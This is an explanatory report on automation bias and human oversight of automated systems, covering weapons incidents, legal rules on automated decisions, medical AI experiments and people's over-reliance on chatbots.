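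On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had heard several times that cruise missiles were coming. They could not reach their superiors for permission to fire and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the computer to confuse the two. If so, people had full formal control and still made the wrong decision. Some commentators called the crew badly trained, so the case doesn't show that a well-trained crew would have failed too. Bode and Watts reply that even well-trained crews have trouble understanding the situation when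 operating such systems.

Air France Flight 447 is a clearer example of trained people failing. On 1 June 2009, ice disrupted its airspeed measurements over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Breaking Defense explains that the aircraft normally blocked dangerous control movements, but had switched to an emergency mode that did not, and the pilots had experienced that mode only in simulators. Kahn and colleagues also blame the flood of alerts, which made it very hard to recognise what was happening. The pilots had the authority they needed, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

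Bode and Watts therefore set three conditions for meaningful human control of a weapon. Operators must know how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. They must also be able to stop an attack. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea", since it cannot give operators missing information or more time.

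### Evidence on knowledge and training

Few experiments test directly whether training makes people better judges of a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in each of ten test rounds. In most test rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

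Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern is causal, a short introduction to AI could make operators rely on it more.

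However, someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice is right to switch. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, so knowledge may have helped them choose when to switch. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Operators also need to know when their particular missile system tends to fail, and general knowledge of AI can't replace that.

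*What is Human in Judgment?* comes closer to testing military training. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with right advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

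The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The comparison group switched about equally often either way. Lee and See include this kind of response to a system's reliability in what they call calibrated trust.

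Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The comparison group had answered three years earlier and came from nine countries. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with 52%. In the adjusted analysis, neither practice scores nor AI background significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. This weakens the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their military education could still have helped in some other way, or West Point may select people who are harder to sway.

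Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that training did not reduce under-reliance. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have counted people who were right from the start, and had no reason to switch, as rejecting the advice. They counted someone as following advice only if that person switched answers, and their totals roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

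Expertise can also fade once people start using a machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after.

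The drop of six percentage points fits Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use. But the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Seasonal or other changes over time could also have contributed. If the loss of skill is real, it happened quickly, but these doctors still detected adenomas at about four fifths of their earlier rate. A system that starts under effective human control may thus become more automatic in practice as its users lose the ability to catch its errors, even if the machine and the official procedure stay the same.

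### Who is responsible?

If a machine determines the outcome, it seems unfair to blame its operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the machine, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France 447, where public criticism focused on the pilots.

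In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) see the same pattern in accidents with partly automated cars. Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla replied that the accident could only have happened if he was not paying attention, despite the car's warnings. Canellas and Haga compare drivers who supervise partial automation to someone on a two-person assignment whose teammate has the only instructions. The teammate may stop at any moment, and that person must then finish the work immediately and take all the blame if the team fails.

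They also argue that a designer can be legally liable for an accident if scientists already knew that it was systematically related to a precaution the designer had failed to take. Nearly 70 years of research had shown that people monitor automation poorly and struggle to take over suddenly, so in their view these crashes were foreseeable and drivers were not solely to blame.

This does not excuse every operator. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He acknowledged that this was not a recommended use, and he needed no further training to know that he should watch the road. If control comes in degrees, responsibility should too, and a driver who chooses to read emails is more responsible than a Patriot operator who has one minute to act and a misleading screen. The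 people who set the training, choose the mode or sell the system may be responsible in both cases, because they had time to think about what the operator could do.

The legal scholar Ben Green extended the criticism to governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in public decisions. He argued that these policies give a false sense of security, because research suggests that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

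The claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about what people can do, because it depends on whether agencies would have dropped or improved their algorithms without the promise of human oversight. An official who catches few errors may still be useful in other ways, such as hearing an appeal from someone with unusual circumstances. But that is a poor reason to rely on the official to catch the algorithm's ordinary mistakes.

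### Token human involvement in European law

Under EU data protection law, a person's formal approval may not count as a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

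In guidance revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected this approach. They wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. This is close to Hawley's argument, but it refers to competence rather than training. The guidance also requires authority as a separate condition, since even an expert employee has no control if managers forbid any departure from the computer's result.

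In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

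The Court's test measures the machine's influence on the outcome, whereas the test in the guidance is closer to measuring whether a person could have corrected a mistake. But a lender may draw strongly on a score either because its staff cannot judge it or because they can and find it nearly always right. In the earlier calculation, even the skilled crew left more than 98% of the machine's outputs unchanged. The Court's test has a practical advantage for someone refused a loan, because a pattern of refusals is easier to prove than a clerk's incompetence.

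### The Lavender target lists

The most serious allegation of token human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. One officer described his role as a "stamp of approval". The reviews were this brief even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

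If those accounts are accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. Even if it caught, say, one error in 20, 9.5% of the people on the list would still be there wrongly. More expertise would have helped little, because 20 seconds is too short to investigate someone.

The Israeli army denied the report. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, in their article on West Point cadets, also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

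That would change who was in control, though it would not necessarily make the targeting more accurate. A commander who accepts a list knowing that one name in ten is wrong has decided how many mistakes to tolerate. The officers who approve the names afterwards may have little influence, but automation bias would not explain the errors. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about armed forces in general. If personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures.

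### Rules on human control of weapons

American policy has long required human control of missile defences without clearly defining it. Hawley cites a US law that barred certain strategic missile defences from firing "except by affirmative human decision". When he wrote in 2017, systems such as Patriot had operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for about 20 years. He found that the requirement had little effect, because developers and commanders considered it met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

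The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where waiting for approval can be fatal. But it leaves the armed forces to decide how much judgment is appropriate, and the Army got that wrong with Patriot.

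International texts have begun to mention automation bias by name. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of it. In May 2025, a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called on states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible. Bode and Watts want international law to go further and adopt their three conditions for meaningful control, which would make it harder for a state to satisfy the law just by putting someone at the controls.

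The UN talks have not yet settled the matter. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate elements of an international instrument and to report to a review conference in 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, a question on which they have long disagreed.

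## Do doctors and other professionals follow wrong advice from AI?

Doctors often follow wrong advice from AI, even when they can see evidence against it. They also reject a lot of correct advice, but in most experiments that measured both, they were more accurate with AI than without it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can run controlled experiments, which was not possible with the missile engagements over Iraq. They can give many doctors the same case, decide in advance whether the AI's advice will be right, and compare the doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

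### Early evidence from clinical software

Doctors used advisory software long before today's AI models. *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed research on clinical decision support systems, which give doctors alerts, reminders or suggested diagnoses. In most studies, doctors performed better overall with these systems, but researchers often overlooked the new errors the systems could introduce.

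*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in the reviewed medical studies abandoned a correct judgment for the system's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without the system would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice.

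### Mammograms and brain scans

The effect looked much larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

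| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

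These figures compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without AI. Some would have chosen the wrong category anyway, since all three groups got about one in five wrong even when the suggestion was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, which limits what the experiment can show about real products. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be a poor choice for a clinic.

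*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI system's marks and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both with and without AI for very experienced readers.

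This is good evidence that false marks misled the less experienced readers. It is weaker evidence that the experts were not misled, because there were few of them and because the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did poorly when given wrong suggestions.

### Heat maps that revealed the error

Regulators have hoped that clinicians will catch an AI model's mistakes if they can see what it based its answer on. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

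The clinicians assessed two patients unaided and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, an overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the prediction.

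| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions without heat maps reduced the clinicians' accuracy from 73.0% unaided to about 62%. Adding heat maps recovered roughly two points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the true benefit could be as high as 7.2 points, but that would still leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

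When a model was responding to the patient's age, the heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density as people get older, instead of the lungs. To recognize this clue, a clinician had to know that a highlight marks a reason for the prediction, and then ask why a collarbone, for example, would have anything to do with pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This counts as automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' test because the contrary evidence was on the screen, even though it took some thought to interpret.

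### Advice from language models

A language model such as ChatGPT can explain its answer in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Training in AI did not protect doctors from its errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors were registered in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations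 for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors with the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, but the altered recommendations contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with wrong advice.

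The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, though not enough. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the doctors who received some wrong advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured doctors' accuracy before and after they saw an AI's answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. After committing to an answer, they saw one from CORA, a language model system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

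The next table is worked out from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They did not switch to the right answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right. Both rates are close to 35%, but the second situation was much more common, so under-reliance caused more errors on this test than over-reliance did. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have beaten their own 82.6% by accepting all its answers.

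CORA might do less well in a clinic. The questions came from published collections that may have been in its language model's training data, and they listed possible answers, which real cases don't.

The physicians relied on CORA mainly when they thought a citation supported its answer. This was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer from CORA seemed well supported, the physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for CORA's answer.

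The result doesn't prove that the citations caused the switch, because the numbers are small and the physicians rated the citations themselves. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge how well the citations supported an answer separately from whether the answer was correct, but a physician who was already half persuaded may have read a source generously.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept about two thirds of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they showed some automation bias but much less than total deference. The researchers say that automation bias would have meant accepting correct advice readily and almost never resisting wrong advice, and that the physicians were more discriminating. That standard is too strict, since even Skitka's students would not count as biased under it.

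### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

A doctor who uses the same system for months can compare its advice with what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians to test whether they would learn from such experience.

The 105 physicians in the final sample of the first experiment had an average of 13 years' experience. They had to imagine treating 60 patients who had a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was useless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

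The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%, but they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

It was reasonable for the physicians to start with the patients whom the AI had marked as likely to benefit, but this limited what they could learn. On average they treated about 27 of the 30 highly sensitive patients, so they could see what happened without the drug in only about three. In the other group they treated about 17 and left 13 untreated, and their estimate for that group was almost exactly right. They also saw about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, because the drug was effective and they had given it to more patients in the first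 group. Anyone who compared recoveries without allowing for the number of patients treated would have concluded that the AI was correct.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect in either group. The physicians still generally trusted the classification and failed to realise that the drug didn't work.

Neither experiment shows that wrong advice is more misleading when it comes from AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier research on anonymous internet users, who were not explicitly told that the classification came from AI. In the first experiment with physicians, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its classification more closely than the others.

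### Professionals who give AI too little weight

Radiologists have also erred in the opposite direction. Economists recruited professional radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and showed them chest X-rays alone, with an AI prediction, with information about the patient's clinical context, or with both. The clinical context improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not.

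The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their readings were based on the same image. A radiologist and the AI may both mistake a shadow on an X-ray for pneumonia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as with the Patriot crew's IFF check on the Tornado.

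Research on public administration has found little general deference to algorithms. In a series of Dutch experiments, people judged teachers after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Those who read that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who read that it came from a human expert.

Participants in the second of these experiments were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found neither general deference to the algorithm nor a greater tendency to follow negative predictions about minority teachers. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over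 a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which the researchers suggested had made officials more alert.

Selective deference would be a serious weakness in an official who is supposed to oversee an algorithm. If the algorithm has learned from biased records, many of its mistakes will match the stereotype, and such an official is least likely to question those mistakes.

Front-line officials Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* described a similar independence. Most often they combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment. Some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But interviews can miss deference that people don't notice in themselves, as the phantom memories of Mosier's pilots suggest.

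*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written in a working clinic by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The notes did not differ significantly on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and the researchers concluded that physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's content. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, so the comparison does not show what physicians would do with a bad suggestion.

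### Why the findings differ

Professionals can both give AI too little weight and follow its wrong advice, and the same habit can produce both errors. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, and at least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI prediction. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

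Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 80% and settles on 60%. If the true figure is 80%, she has given the AI too little weight, but if it is 40%, the same adjustment has moved her 20 points away from the right answer. A researcher who studies a very accurate AI will mostly see the first error, while one who plants wrong predictions will see the second.

The experiments also compare different things. The Dutch researchers tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. The medical trials tested whether wrong advice makes doctors less accurate, and none of the results above compares AI with an equally wrong colleague. Doctors might defer to both, in which case the danger shown in the medical trials would still be real but would apply to wrong advice from any source.

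People who answer before seeing AI advice may hold on to their answers too firmly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament where teams agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and dropped a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer when one of the AI systems repeated it, failing to switch to the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

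The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's suggestion along with the mammogram, which may be one reason they did so badly. But the order in which people see the AI's advice cannot explain everything. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, some clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and others afterwards, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

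How easily people can see an error probably matters more. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study nearly always resisted a wrong answer if they found no citation to support it. The quiz players were more willing to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation pointed to specific clues in the question, and they soon learned which systems to distrust because they kept finding out who had been right. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% during the tournament. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also received immediate feedback, but no single patient could prove the classification wrong. To see the error, they would have had to tally treated and untreated patients separately in each group, which few people do in their heads.

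Expertise usually helps people resist wrong advice from AI. Experienced readers were less easily misled by the AI in both imaging experiments, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied on it less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions in plain language. The tool's wrong explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some. But Gor and colleagues found that the most skilled quiz teams were particularly likely to stick with a wrong answer once an AI agreed with it.

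The effect of high stakes is harder to judge, because the patients in most of these experiments were imaginary or had been diagnosed long before. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful but usually less time. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, time pressure did not make pathologists reverse correct judgments more often, but it made them rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they did reverse them. High stakes may also make a radiologist who fears missing a cancer accept a false alarm more readily than false reassurance, which might be why inexperienced radiologists were so willing to follow suggestions that were too high.

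### Harm from wrong advice and overall benefit

Qazi and colleagues' trial measured the harm done by wrong recommendations, which is only part of what a doctor or hospital needs to know about an aid. Its overall effect also depends on how much it helps when it is right and how often it is wrong. If g is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, h is the loss when it is wrong and e is its error rate, the net effect is

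(1 − e)g − eh

In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians' correct answers rose from 473 to 577 on the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a gain of about 16 percentage points. On the 92 decisions where it was wrong, their correct answers fell from 48 to 31, a loss of about 18 points. Because CORA was wrong in only one decision out of eight, physicians' overall accuracy still rose by almost 12 points. If they had reacted the same way to a worse system, it could have been wrong nearly half the time before the benefit disappeared.

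The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had much less room for error. They gained 2.9 points from the ordinary model and lost 11.3 from the biased ones, so they would have broken even if about one prediction in five had come from a biased model. With heat maps to explain the predictions, they would have broken even at about one in three. Explanations can therefore be worth having even if they fail to protect clinicians from a bad model, as long as they make a good model more useful.

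These calculations assume that people would treat a less reliable system the same way, which is doubtful over a long period. A trial in normal practice doesn't need this assumption because it measures the results directly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet on a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard two radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

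This is strong evidence that AI support improved detection, but it does not show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. They could have accepted most of those mistakes and still found more cancers, as long as the AI helped them find more tumours than it caused them to miss. The benefit in Sweden is therefore consistent with the harm that Dratsch and colleagues measured.

Good average accuracy can also hide harm to a particular group. The model that associated old age with pneumonia would mostly mislead doctors about patients over 80. In a hospital with few such patients, doctors might become more accurate overall while diagnosing the oldest patients less accurately than before.

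## How does automation bias appear with chatbots and AI agents?

People often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, and having access to one tends to make them more confident. With AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps, automation bias can also mean approving an action without reading it properly. Experiments have measured both, but there is much less evidence on how reliance changes over months of use.

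### Advice without a gauge

A chatbot gives advice on almost any subject, in fluent prose and usually with reasons, whereas a cockpit fire warning covers one kind of event and the pilot can check it against other instruments. Wharton (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes the novelty as "the option to defer thinking entirely, on any question, at any moment". This breadth makes trust harder to calibrate, because someone who has found a chatbot excellent at drafting letters has learned little about its accuracy on case law.

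People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its reply with. The explanation it gives isn't an independent check, because the same model generated it. Jovchevski and colleagues count accepting a wrong answer as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the user, which would exclude much misplaced reliance on chatbots. Lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot usually do meet this criterion, because they can look up the cases.

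In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and his firm filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it replied yes. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court cases involving content invented by AI, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025. Some of these cases involved people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation. The count includes only inventions that somebody caught, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI.

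### The cost of correcting an error

In an experiment described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants used the table to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared these suggestions by hand. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

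Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and missed more errors, which suggests that some people accept an answer to save themselves work. They were still right slightly more often (68% of the time, compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, but the difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that included other factors.

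Just under half the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics, although the sceptics more often rejected correct suggestions. But the sceptics had an unusual advantage in this test, because most of the suggestions were wrong. If the system had been wrong only once in 20 times, they might have done worse than people who accepted every suggestion.

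Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so some of the missed errors may have had little to do with AI. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules, and many would probably have struggled with those tables anyway. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were not more careful later. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that people pay more attention after a failure only if they notice it.

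Paid online participants may also have less reason to check than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were also experts in their own field, so realistic work does not guarantee careful checking.

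### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They tested for this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

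In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven such puzzles alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

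When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, its wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they consulted it.

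Even so, access to this chatbot helped on average. Although it was wrong about half the time, people who could use it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those working alone. Compared with working alone, the share they solved was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 14 points lower when it was wrong. If they had relied on it just as much however often it failed, it could have been wrong nearly two thirds of the time before they did worse than people without it. This is partly because they would have got more than half of the puzzles wrong on their own, which limited how much bad advice could lower their scores.

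In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. Many people could therefore catch the chatbot's errors but did not normally do so. The paid participants also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, so they may have thought harder about everything.

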